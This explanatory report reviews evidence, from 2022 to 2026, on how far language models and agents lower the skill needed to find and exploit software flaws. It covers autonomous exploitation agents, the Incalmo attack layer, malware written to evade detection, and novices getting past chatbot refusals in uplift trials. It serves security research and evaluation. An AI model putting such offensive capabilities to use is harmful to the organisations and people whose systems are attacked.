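# How language models lower the skill needed for penetration testing and vulnerability research

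## What the skill barrier is and how it is measured

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to report its weaknesses. Vulnerability research is the search for unknown security flaws in software and the study of whether anyone could use them. Both used to take years to learn, and this skill barrier stopped most would-be attackers. Since late 2022, general-purpose language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have taken over parts of the work. It is hard to establish how far the barrier has fallen because most tests measure what a model can do, and only a few measure what an untrained person can do with it.

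Professional testers differ from criminals in having permission. A client agrees in advance which machines the tester may attack (the scope of the test), and many companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report insecure systems. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, a study of who does what in cybercrime, note that the US Department of Justice announced in May 2022 that good-faith security research should not lead to charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

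Penetration testers and real attackers use largely the same techniques. The Institute of Coding's *Cybersecurity Skills*, a catalogue of professional skills, defines penetration testing as work that demonstrates how an adversary could defeat an organisation's security, which is hard to do without acting as the adversary would. Collier and Clayton credit successful criminal and state intruders with much the same skills as the attackers a company hires to test its own security, including considerable tacit knowledge that comes only with experience. This overlap makes the knowledge awkward to restrict. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders privileged access to AI, classes exploit generation as dual-use and would expand honest researchers' access to it.

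A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's invoices. An exploit is code or a sequence of actions that takes advantage of such a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw not yet known to those who could fix it. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an N-day. A fix usually exists by then, but the flaw stays open on every system whose owner has not installed it. *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002), written at the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to internet attacks, draws the usual life of a flaw as a curve. An advanced intruder finds the flaw and breaks into a few systems, crude tools spread, novices start using them, somebody automates the tools, incidents peak, and fixes slowly bring the number down. The hard work of discovery is over long before the peak. According to Collier and Clayton, even professional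 intruders, including penetration testers, criminal gangs and state groups, almost invariably work from a list of known exploits.

### Six activities

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of human testers working with and without language models, divides a penetration test into six activities: gathering information, choosing a weakness, building the exploit, moving further into the system, verifying the result, and reporting.

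She starts by finding out which of the retailer's machines can be reached from the internet and what software each one runs. She finds the website, the mail server and an old staff-rota system that everyone has forgotten. Tools for this have existed for decades, but she needed training to understand how company networks fit together and to spot the one odd line in long, mostly dull output.

Next she has to choose which weakness to try first. The rota system is two years behind on updates and has a publicly known flaw, while the website's login page behaves a little strangely. She chooses the rota system. A beginner could perhaps have listed both candidates, but ranking them well took experience with many earlier systems, and little of that experience is in any textbook.

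Building the exploit was often the hardest part. It meant turning the public notice's general description of the flaw into something that worked against a specific version on a specific machine. That took programming skill, and sometimes an understanding of how software behaves at a much lower level than most programmers work at. Collier and Clayton rank people who take apart a vendor's fix to work out which flaw it repairs as more skilled still.

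Once she controls the rota server, she begins moving further into the network. A password in a file on the server also opens a shared drive, which leads to payroll. This step required a system administrator's knowledge of how organisations set up accounts and permissions, and where they get careless.

Then she verifies the result. Security tools report false successes, so she opens one dummy record that the retailer has planted and keeps the evidence. This used to require enough understanding to doubt her own tools. Finally, she reports to the retailer what she found, how serious it is and what to fix first, which used to require some understanding of the business as well as its computer systems.

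An attacker can skip much of this work. A criminal doesn't have to write a report, and Collier and Clayton point out that a criminal can do well by running a few exploits against many targets, while a tester has to list everything that one company must fix. If one system in 500 has a given flaw, an attacker who tries 10,000 systems will get into about 20 of them without choosing targets carefully. A tool that only supplies a working exploit therefore helps this kind of attacker more than it helps a thorough tester.

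### The barrier before language models

On 19 May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a hacker group from Boston, testified before the US Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs under names such as Mudge, Kingpin and Space Rogue. The National Security Archive (2019) counts it among the first congressional hearings specifically on cybersecurity. In the exchange that made the hearing famous, printed in the U.S. Senate's transcript, *S. Hrg. 105-609*, the chairman asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable for the entire nation within 30 minutes. Mudge said they could, and that one of them would be enough.

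The seven had years of experience. One had worked as a commercial software developer for more than ten years. Another was 28 and had been involved with computers, telecommunications and security for 14 years. Space Rogue had no formal computer training, so the barrier had less to do with formal education than with years of practice.

L0pht was itself helping to lower the skill barrier. The group said that security experts had claimed uncovering a Windows NT password would take thousands of years, but that its program L0phtCrack did it in days or sometimes hours. Military, government and corporate security teams ran the program on their own passwords without having to rediscover the weakness it exploited. Mudge explained the purpose of a modest barrier to the senators by comparing it to a bicycle lock, which can be picked but sends "the ankle-biters, the novices" to the next bike.

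In computer security, "script kiddies" were novices who ran attack tools written by others and had little idea how they worked. A chart in Lipson's 2002 report shows the sophistication of attacks rising between 1980 and 2000 while the average intruder's technical knowledge falls. Lipson attributes this to skilled attackers, who routinely built toolkits that a novice could use with a click of the mouse. The chart's vertical axis runs from "low" to "high" without units, so it reflects CERT's judgement rather than a measurement. CERT did count incidents, which rose from 6 in 1988 to 52,658 in 2001, but the internet also grew enormously over those years.

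Twenty years later, Collier and Clayton found an economy built on the same division of labour. Sellers of "ransomware as a service" provided the malicious software, the dashboards and the storage for stolen data, and left the buyer to deliver the software, set the ransom and collect it. The vast majority of those who did direct, serious harm were what Collier and Clayton call entrepreneurs, who rarely had any real knowledge of technology. The British teenagers who broke into the internet provider TalkTalk in 2015 used a method older than they were, yet the company called them "very smart". Collier and Clayton observe that attackers, victims, police and security vendors all gain from calling an attack sophisticated. The same incentive may apply when any of them calls an attack AI-powered.

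In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes this history as the separation of skill and ability, which used to go together. He gives no formal definitions, but he uses skill to mean what a person has learned and ability to mean what the person can get done. The L0pht members had both, though Schneier thinks their 30-minute claim was partly real and partly bravado. Script kiddies had some ability and almost no skill. He argues that AI is now widening the gap faster than earlier tools did. He also argues that the long training of a doctor or an engineer instils a code of conduct, and that people who get the ability without the training have often never belonged to a profession with rules. He offers no data for this.

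One reader objected in a comment on the essay that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, since a defence that stops one stops them all. That seems right for a single well-maintained system, as long as the attackers' tools stay the same. It is less convincing for the internet as a whole, where many systems are poorly maintained and more attackers will try more of them. The objection also assumes that unskilled attackers have not become more capable, which is what the measurements are meant to test.

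### Chatbots and agents

Unlike a script kiddie's tool, which does one fixed job, a language model can take on jobs nobody programmed in advance. How much this helps a beginner depends on whether the model only answers questions or also runs tools. With a chatbot, the beginner has to apply the advice to the target, interpret the resulting error and decide what to ask next. An agent is a language model that runs tools and carries out many steps itself.

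In a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, the US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes for testing AI, described how the model operates as an agent. Ordinary software called a scaffold sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, and a record of everything tried so far. The scaffold turns the model's reply into a command, runs it in a sealed-off machine, and adds the outcome to the record. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its allowance.

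A model's performance depends a good deal on its scaffold. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), improved the scaffold around one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's best scaffold also matched an ordinary one with about 13% as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, which are used to measure its running cost). Specialists did that tuning over two weeks. A beginner gets whatever scaffold comes with the product, so a laboratory result for "the model alone" can include quite a lot of expert help.

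### Capture-the-flag tasks and the four difficulty levels

A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained security puzzle. A deliberately weak system contains a hidden string, the flag, and whoever finds it has solved the puzzle. Evaluators like CTFs because marking them takes no judgement. Grading their difficulty is less simple. Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles that the American institute used on o1, lists the time the first human team needed in competition, which ranges from under ten minutes to many hours. AISI grades by the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the four levels for a set of 70 tasks:

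| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, limited cybersecurity experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The lowest level, technical non-expert, requires more skill than its name suggests. AISI's example is a data analyst, and the scale has no level for somebody who has never written code. The boundaries between levels have also changed. The Trends Report puts apprentice level at less than one year of experience, so apprentice scores from different publications may not be comparable.

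The levels grade tasks rather than users. Solving a practitioner-level puzzle normally takes a person several years of learning, but a model's success at one doesn't show that a data analyst with the same model could do a practitioner's job, because a CTF removes two of the things a beginner finds hardest. *PACEbench* (2025), a set of tests meant to be more realistic, describes CTFs as resting on an "assumption of guilt", meaning that the agent knows from the start that the target has a flaw. The flag also settles whether the attack worked, so nobody has to verify the result.

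The flag also makes it easy to try again. On Cybench, o1 succeeded in 35% of single attempts but solved 45% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. A beginner can benefit from repeated attempts only where success is as easy to recognise as it is with a flag.

Both people and models can take CTFs. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gave an AI framework to one person with a systems engineering background but no hacking experience, and compared the results with those of competition entrants. A single participant cannot show how beginners vary. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people, ranging from those with no expertise to experts, through a live contest. Studies like these can test real beginners, but the participants know there is something to find.

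### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an evaluator can try a full multi-step attack. Ranges mainly test moving further into a network, which most CTFs leave out. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The score is the number of steps completed, so partial progress counts. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the speaker stresses that an agent on a range has to backtrack and use what it found in one part of the network elsewhere.

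If an agent completes a range on a plain instruction, its user did not need to know how to do the steps in between, so ranges are informative about beginners in this respect. But the attack begins with access to the network already gained, so the result does not show whether the user could have got in. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an April 2026 report on an Anthropic model, adds that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Experienced intruders worry about alarms all the time, but a beginner might not know that they exist, and a range without alarms cannot show how much that ignorance would hinder an attack.

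### Time horizons

A time horizon summarizes a model's results on many tasks as one number. Evaluators record or estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run the model on all the tasks, and work out how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert t minutes, the 80% horizon is the t at which P(t) = 0.8. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a horizon of 16 minutes at 2.5 million tokens per task.

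The number is useful for tracking progress over time, but it is less precise than it looks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, so the measure can't track further progress once models solve nearly all of them.

A horizon measures tasks by how long they take an expert. Sixteen minutes of an expert's work might take a data analyst a weekend, or be beyond them altogether, and in that respect a horizon understates what a beginner gains. The success rate can make it overstate the gain. If an attack needs five such tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, then with no retries and independent failures it has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of succeeding. An expert would notice which step had failed and repair it, but a beginner may not notice.

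### Randomised uplift trials

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. To measure it, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give both the same task and amount of time, and let only one group use the AI. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group contained the better hackers. With few participants, it helps to match them first, as Yu and colleagues did when they paired testers by experience and randomised within each pair.

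The measured uplift from a model depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. In one of AISI's biology studies, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of 0.25), the AI group's odds would have been about 1.18 and its success rate about 54%. In security, the fair comparison is with a beginner who has a search engine and thirty years of other people's attack tools, because almost any software would show uplift over a beginner with nothing.

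This is the only one of the four methods that measures beginners directly, but it is slow and expensive. A trial takes months to recruit for, run and score, and a newer model may be out by then. Volunteers may also not be typical novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* warns that people already interested in security and AI tools, or confident with them, may have been more likely to take part. A null result from a small trial is also ambiguous, because wide differences in ability among a dozen participants can hide the effect of a useful tool.

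## Late 2022 to 2025: from advice on single steps to agents that complete them

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and experienced hackers soon published accounts of using it in their work. These accounts offered little evidence of how much it helped beginners, because the hackers already knew what to ask. Hamin and Scott (2024) looked at both groups in *Hacking with AI*, a February report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They divided an attack into five stages, condensed from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. For each stage, they asked whether language models made skilled attackers better and whether the models let new people become attackers.

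Hamin and Scott found that language models gave modest help at most stages of an attack. They expected unskilled attackers to gain more than skilled ones in reconnaissance, which means gathering information about targets. A model could quickly collect public information about many targets and point a newcomer to scanning tools that skilled attackers already used. They gave little weight to a 2023 test in which ChatGPT answered questions about an organisation's website, because nobody had checked whether the answers were true.

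When people tried to gain access to a system, models helped most with writing, such as drafting a deceptive email for somebody who didn't speak the victim's language well. In two studies, emails by experienced people got more clicks than emails by models, so the benefit went mainly to beginners and to anyone who wanted to send many emails. The evidence that models helped with software flaws was much weaker. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, was not significantly better at spotting flaws in Java code than a dummy program that guessed according to how common each type was. OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-4 was poor at building exploits.

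Hamin and Scott found hardly any research on moving further into a network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had concluded a month earlier that AI would give unskilled attackers no advantage at this stage. The published successes at the last two stages, doing damage and hiding from defenders, depended heavily on the human. One researcher got ChatGPT to write malware that evaded detection, but only by asking for each evasive feature, which a beginner would not have known to do.

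Hamin and Scott had also run a small experiment in June 2023. Over a week, four people played online hacking games, using ChatGPT for some levels and Google for others. Three had never written code, and the fourth had three years of coding experience. ChatGPT was much faster than Google for finding a simple command to search files. It helped less as the levels came to resemble real attacks, partly because it refused more questions and partly because it gave wrong answers that participants could not recognise as wrong. They did get past some of the refusals. In one puzzle, ChatGPT returned a string with 25 of 30 characters in the right place, and the error was easy to miss because the beginning and end were correct.

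One participant followed a wrong answer of this kind for more than an hour and called the chatbot's friendliness "a false comfort". Another found the puzzles far easier with ChatGPT but felt that Google gave a better understanding of the work. Four people are too few to estimate how much a chatbot helps, but the experiment shows one way it can fail beginners, who have to check each answer but lack the knowledge to do so reliably.

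In early 2024, Hamin and Scott saw no evidence that a language model could carry out several stages of an attack without a human. GPT-4 did best in a test of 27 models on everyday computer tasks, completing 42% of the command-line tasks and 29% of the website tasks. Hamin and Scott thought this might be good enough for reconnaissance, where failure has minor consequences, but not for a whole attack.

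### Fifteen known flaws

Two months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Illinois, reported that an agent could do one of the hard steps by itself. "One-day" means the same as N-day. The researchers collected 15 real flaws in websites, Python packages and other open-source software, and rebuilt each vulnerable system in isolation. They gave the agent the flaw's public description, a web browser, web search and tools to write and run code. The scaffold was only 91 lines long.

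They tested ten models in this scaffold. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts, and 40% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exploited none.

Without the public description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%). It identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. The agent tended to try variations of one type of attack without going back to consider another. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw was harder for the agent than exploiting it. When the agent had the public description, it did not have to choose the weakness, which is one of the six activities. Needing a description is less of a limitation for attackers than it sounds, since Collier and Clayton observed that even professional intruders nearly always work from known exploits.

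An attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per successful exploit including failed attempts. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25 per flaw, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour. Both assumptions are rough, so the comparison mainly shows that cost would not deter anyone.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, cites Rohlf's argument that the GPT-4 agent may simply have applied exploits that other people had already published. Fang and colleagues point out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited nine of those. But the agent could search the web, so this doesn't fully answer Rohlf. Outsiders also had trouble checking this because Fang and colleagues did not publish their prompts, at OpenAI's request.

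The objection matters a lot for whether GPT-4 could build exploits but less for the skill barrier, because beginners struggle to find a published exploit, adapt it to a particular machine and get it to run. The other nine models ran in the same scaffold and did none of this. The study does not compare GPT-4 with an untrained person using a search engine. It does include two conventional scanning programs, which scored zero, but that comparison is not much use here because neither program can exploit flaws autonomously and Fang and colleagues could not run them on several of the 15.

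The Illinois group then tested teams of agents that used messages to share what they learned. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), these teams also exploited previously unknown flaws.

Agents did worse in a test that Meta published in July 2024. Wan and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 405B, attack a single Windows machine in a simulated ransomware operation. In 85 runs of up to 100 steps each, the models were good at finding out what was on the network and sometimes identified a weakness, but Wan and colleagues describe the attempts to run exploits as entirely unsuccessful. The agents had no description of a specific flaw to work from. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried the more elaborate prompting methods then in use, and that attackers who put more effort into the scaffold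 might do better.

### Novices with a chatbot

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* also includes a trial with 62 Meta employees. Half of them specialised in attacking systems. The rest were technical people without security expertise, which roughly matches AISI's "technical non-expert". Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice machine using the open web. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour attacking a different machine of similar difficulty, this time with Llama 3 405B in a chat window. The model was unmoderated. It had no connection to the target, so participants copied text back and forth themselves.

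The attack on each machine had four phases: scanning the network, identifying the vulnerability, exploiting it, and gaining full control. The 31 novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases (about 26%) in the hour without the model and 39 (about 31%) in the hour with it, a relative increase of 22%. For phases that a novice finished both times, the model saved about nine minutes. No novice completed all four phases in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model.

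Neither change was statistically significant. For the novices, the test gave p = 0.34, so a difference at least this large would turn up about a third of the time if the model had no effect. Of the 31 novices, 22 felt that they had learned faster with the model, but how much people felt it had helped was only very weakly related to how much time they had saved.

Everyone used the model in the second hour, so this was not a randomised trial. Practice in the first hour could have made the model look more useful than it was, while tiredness or an upcoming meeting could have made it look less useful. Both machines were among the easiest on the training site that hosted them. Meta was about to release the model for anyone to download and had an interest in a reassuring result, although Wan and colleagues list these weaknesses at length. They conclude that any benefit to novices was "marginal and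 inconsistent". The data fit that conclusion, but they also fit a moderate benefit that a trial of this size would probably have missed.

In mid-2024, GPT-4 running as an agent could exploit most of a set of vulnerabilities when given their descriptions, while people using Llama 3 405B as a chatbot did hardly better than people using a search engine. These results are compatible because the agent ran its own commands, while the chatbot's users had to run theirs themselves. But the models and tasks were different, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from the software that let GPT-4 act as an agent.

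### Networks, and getting the commands right

The Illinois agent attacked one flawed program at a time. In January 2025, Singer, Jain and colleagues tested models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each (*On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*). One replicated the network of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, using public accounts of its data breach, and another was based on the Colonial Pipeline attack. In most of the networks, the goal was to break in, move from machine to machine and copy out all the critical data.

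Three leading models, working at the command line, made five attempts at each network, and none completed an attack. In the best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied one of 25 files. When the researchers typed in commands from PentestGPT, a system that advises a human operator, no files were copied.

To find out why, Singer and colleagues drew each network as an attack graph. Each point is something the attacker has achieved, such as discovering a machine or gaining access to it, and each line is an action that leads from one point to another. The Equifax-style network had 246 points. Across the ten networks, the models reached between 1% and 30% of the points. Many of their commands were irrelevant, meaning that they could not lead anywhere on the graph, such as an attempt to exploit a flaw that the machine didn't have. Others were sensible choices that the model wrote incorrectly.

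Singer and colleagues then put a layer of ordinary software called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model named a task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, instead of writing the commands itself. Incalmo then carried it out with commands that the researchers had already got right. Incalmo also kept a record of what the attacker had learned so far, and could show the model which actions were possible from its current position. With this help, models fully succeeded in five of the ten networks and partly in four others.

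A small increase in the share of commands a model gets right can greatly raise its chance of completing a long attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs 50 commands and any mistake ends it. A model that gets 95% of its commands right will complete the attack about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). At 99.5%, it will complete the attack about 78% of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the true effect is smaller.

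The Incalmo layer mattered more than model size. Smaller models with it fully succeeded in five networks, while larger models without it fully succeeded in none. When the researchers removed only the part of Incalmo that carried out tasks, no model even partly achieved any of its goals. So in early 2025, models could often choose a workable next step but could not reliably carry it out.

Building Incalmo took a great deal of human skill, as did building the toolkits that Lipson described in 2002. Someone who already has such a layer needs little skill to use it, since the researchers only had to tell the model about Incalmo, the scenario and the goal. But Incalmo contained only five exploits. Anthropic, which took part in the research, adds that the attacks used only known vulnerabilities, that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that nobody was defending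 the networks. An attacker would have had to extend Incalmo considerably before it threatened a real company.

### Where AI makes an attack cheaper

A model that makes an easy stage of an attack easier saves existing attackers some time, but it may not change who can attack if another stage still stops most people. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) assessed each stage by the time, labour and knowledge it requires and the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that are hard enough to hold attackers up. Making a bottleneck easier can allow people to attack who could not do so before.

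Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, which they compare to measuring inflation by the price of a fixed basket of goods. To choose the attacks, they used more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. They then commissioned 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks, so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

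Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, solved 12 of the 50. It solved both of the trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. Its results also varied a lot by type of skill:

| Skill | Challenges solved |
| --- | --- |
| Avoiding detection and adapting to defences | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
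| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

The high score for avoiding detection is surprising, because people need experience to do this. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that these challenges seldom need a long series of perfectly written commands. When the model failed, it usually made simple errors in its commands or kept trying slight variations of generic attacks, much like the models Singer and colleagues tested.

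Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could neither carry out an attack from start to finish nor help significantly with a high-impact one. They thought AI at that point let attackers work faster and at larger scale but didn't give them new abilities. This fits the exploitation score, since the bottleneck that had kept most beginners out was still there. But the researchers allowed the model only 30 commands per challenge and tested one of Google's faster and cheaper models. A test by the security company Forescout that spring showed that better models were already available.

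### Fifty models in the hands of an opportunist

Between February and April 2025, Forescout tested more than 50 models, including open-weight models, commercial products and chatbots advertised on criminal forums. It acted as an opportunistic attacker who knows a little about finding flaws and building exploits. In two of the four tasks, the model had to find a flaw in a short piece of code, and in the other two it had to help build a working exploit for a small program.

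Forescout managed to test 44 of the models. Of these, 23 found the flaw in the first piece of code. In the second, 11 fully identified the flaw, and another 11 noticed a related weakness but missed the main problem. Fifteen produced a working exploit for the easier program, and three did so for the harder one. Forescout's 93% failure rate for the harder program includes many models that never attempted it, because a model normally had to pass the easier one first. None of the open-weight models fully solved any of the four tasks.

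The models from criminal forums did better than the open-weight ones, mainly because several were commercial models under another name. A criminal would still have done better with an ordinary commercial chatbot. The forum models were also unreliable. Forescout could not test 12 of the 23 it found, and seven of those appeared to be abandoned, although some had been on sale with "lifetime access" for up to $300.

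Even the three models that succeeded on the harder program needed testers to interpret errors, correct details and steer them away from approaches that could not work. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in its first run after more than two hours of conversation and succeeded on its third. Forescout concluded that low-skilled attackers, who were the most tempted to use AI, often lacked the knowledge to ask the right questions or guide the model. It also warned that a confident tone makes wrong answers more misleading for inexperienced users. Hamin and Scott's participants had the same problem with a much weaker model two years earlier.

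The results also help interpret DeepMind's. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to build the easier exploit, while Gemini 2.5 Pro built both. During its own test, Forescout noticed that tasks that had been difficult in February became more feasible with the newest models in April.

This is good evidence that chatbots had not turned ordinary criminals into exploit developers by the spring of 2025. It is weaker evidence about agents, because Forescout's testers ran the code and reported the errors by hand, and they expected agents to take over some of that work. The tasks were also easier than real ones, because the flaws were in code of about 350 lines and Forescout did not count how often a model reported nonexistent flaws, which would waste a beginner's time.

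### What models could do alone at the end of 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The best models solved just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% on average by late 2025. During 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks.

In early 2023, models could complete tasks without help only if they would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, models could complete tasks that would take an expert more than an hour. AISI estimates that the length of task they could complete doubled about every eight months. These figures count a task length as within reach if models succeed half the time, and they rely on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its exact pace.

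AISI found much less progress on attacks with several stages. One of its cyber ranges has nine flags, and the report gives results for the first three. Models increasingly reached the first and easiest flag, but their success rates on the second and third remained low. AISI tested each flag separately, so mistakes on an earlier flag did not cause these low rates.

For the six activities of a penetration test, the evidence at the end of 2025 was uneven:

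| Activity | What models could do without a person |
| --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Scan a simulated network reliably; less good at working out which findings mattered |
| Choosing a weakness | Sometimes, mostly in small or simple targets |
| Building the exploit | Often, if the flaw was simple or had a public description |
| Moving further inside | Rarely, unless experts had built software to carry out the steps |
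| Verifying the result | Little direct evidence |
| Reporting | Little direct evidence |

The studies seem to disagree about how well models gather information. Wan and colleagues and Singer and colleagues both found that models did it well, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only 11% of DeepMind's information-gathering challenges. This is probably because DeepMind's category was broader. It included researching public sources and deciding which findings were worth pursuing, and beginners need more help with that than with running a scan.

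Verification got little attention because a flag or the researchers themselves usually confirmed success. Fang and colleagues checked by hand whether each of GPT-4's exploits had worked, and Forescout's testers ran the exploits themselves. A beginner working alone would have had neither a flag nor an expert, and so would have depended on the model's own account of whether it had succeeded. Reporting is probably easier for a language model because it is mostly writing. But a client also needs to know which problems to fix first, and none of these studies tested whether a model could judge that.

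## September 2025 to March 2026: trials of what AI assistance gave novices

By late 2025, few researchers had tested what a beginner could do with a language model, and Meta's trial the year before had been inconclusive. AISI commissioned a larger, better-controlled trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Around the same time, other researchers watched beginners use AI in hacking contests and on practice tasks.

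### A randomised trial with 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND asked 157 people to attempt three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a whole attack. The chains covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half of the participants could use AI. Some participants were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, including in cybersecurity.

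The AI group used leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours to work, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later retest of the same challenges with agents. Eight hours is long enough for a beginner to make a mistake, notice it and start again, which Meta's one-hour sessions hardly allowed.

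The trial found no clear evidence that AI helped novices or technical participants complete a whole attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues describe their estimates of this uplift as generally statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

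The results from the harder chains show that a 2025 chatbot was not enough to get most people through, but they are otherwise difficult to interpret. When everyone fails a chain, the pass rate is zero whether the chatbot was useless or got people halfway.

An increase of 18 points sounds large, and it may be real. It can still be statistically insignificant if the groups are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 40 novices in each group, and that 30% finish without AI and 48% finish with it. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

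√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 40) ≈ 0.107, or about 11 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly minus 3 to plus 39 points. Such a result would be consistent with AI having no effect or slightly hurting novices, and also with AI more than doubling the number who finish. A trial would need about 110 novices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 18 points. RAND's trial had 157 participants in total, divided by skill as well as by access to AI.

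Showing that novices gained more than technical participants is even harder. The 18-point and 5-point estimates are both uncertain, and the 13-point difference between them is more uncertain than either. If the technical groups in the invented example were as large and as variable as the novice groups, the interval for that difference would run from about minus 17 to plus 43 points. Aguirre and colleagues therefore call their results limited evidence that AI narrows differences in skill. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain, if many of them could finish it unaided.

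Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference is strong evidence, and Aguirre and colleagues report that the novice result was not statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished is also a problem, because random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. If AI helps some weaker novices finish, their slow times lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison understates how much time the model saved everyone else.

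The clearest pattern was that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. This fits what beginners lack, since someone who has never attacked a machine doesn't know which tool to open first. A chatbot can answer that well even if it can't help much with the exploit five steps later.

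Refusals also limited what the models could contribute. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested the models with the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter, and doesn't show how much the same models would have helped without them. Refusals probably don't fully explain the weak results, since Meta's novices used an unmoderated model and also showed no significant gain, although their model was weaker and they had much less time.

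Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on trials of this kind and found methodological problems at every stage. One remedy they document is a standard library of tasks. This would be especially useful in security, where researchers could pool several small trials on the same tasks into one large enough to detect an 18-point effect. It might also save time, which matters because even the newest models in RAND's trial were about nine months old when RAND published its results.

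### More steps, but few finished attacks

Counting completed steps can detect help from AI that counting finished attacks would miss. For *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight tasks that an unskilled, opportunistic attacker might realistically try. The tasks needed few resources and covered five attack categories in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Experts checked that each task could be completed in a series of smaller steps.

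In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Some worked with code that mid-2025 language models had written, and others had only the internet. On average, those with the code got 0.88 steps further (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

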